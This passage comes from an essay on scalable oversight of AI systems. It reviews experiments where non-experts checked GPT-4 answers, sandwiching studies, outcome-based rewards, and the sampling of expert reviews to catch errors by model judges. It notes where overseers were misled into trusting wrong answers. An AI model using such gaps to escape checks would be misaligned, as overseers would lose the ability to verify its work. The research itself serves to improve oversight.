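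Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. In one, 192 people consulted GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong. In the other experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, some with a guide the model had written. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones.

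The kind of help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts, but that they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. That approach suits fact-checking but may work less well for judging skilled work, because a search mostly finds what people have published and will find no evidence in favour of an unwritten shortcut.

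Sandwiching experiments have a related weakness. Exam questions are convenient because they have agreed answers, but those answers usually come from the textbook. A non-expert who reaches them with a model's help has not shown that they could recognise when a model is right to depart from the textbook. Testing that would require questions whose best answer differs from the textbook's.

Developers may not be using these oversight methods much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

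### Outcomes, experts and samples

An overseer without the skill can still look at results. A manager who knows nothing about copiers can see whether the machine works without understanding the technician's method. When results come quickly and clearly follow from the answer, rewarding them avoids the problem of non-experts' preferences. This works less well in cases like liver cancer, where neither condition held. Somebody also has to decide which results count, since code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

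Another reply is that experts also grade by textbook standards, so replacing lay raters with experts might change little. Feng and colleagues' study gives this some support. The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on all five criteria, and it led by the most on source quality. Its answers may have been better, but a physician with two minutes to compare two answers may use the same checks as a lay rater, and one who grades from a rubric may never use the knowledge that makes them an expert. It would be safer to ask experts what they would do before showing them the model's answer.

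Developers can also consult experts on a sample and use cheaper judges for the rest. Chi and colleagues did this when they had model judges rate nearly 9,000 replies and compared the judges with trained raters on 60 of them. The sample should include randomly chosen answers that all the judges approved. In Afrasyab's study, all four model judges approved a third of the replies that the stricter clinician rejected (8 of 24), so experts who saw only the cases on which the judges disagreed would have missed these.

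Experts don't always have to know the right answer to supervise a model. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes training models on specialists' judgements about which options are definitely wrong, since a specialist can often rule out an option even when the task is too broad for any one person to solve. This would let scarce experts supervise more tasks, but specialists asked only to rule options out could also reject a good shortcut from outside their field.

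Developers can use a sample of expert-reviewed answers to correct the rewards as well as to measure the judges' mistakes. In the example with β at 0.25, if experts found that the textbook and practical answers deserved equal rewards, and developers adjusted the reward model to match, the textbook answer would stay at 30%. This works only if the adjustment carries over to questions the experts never saw and the reward model learns from the sample when a departure from the textbook is justified.
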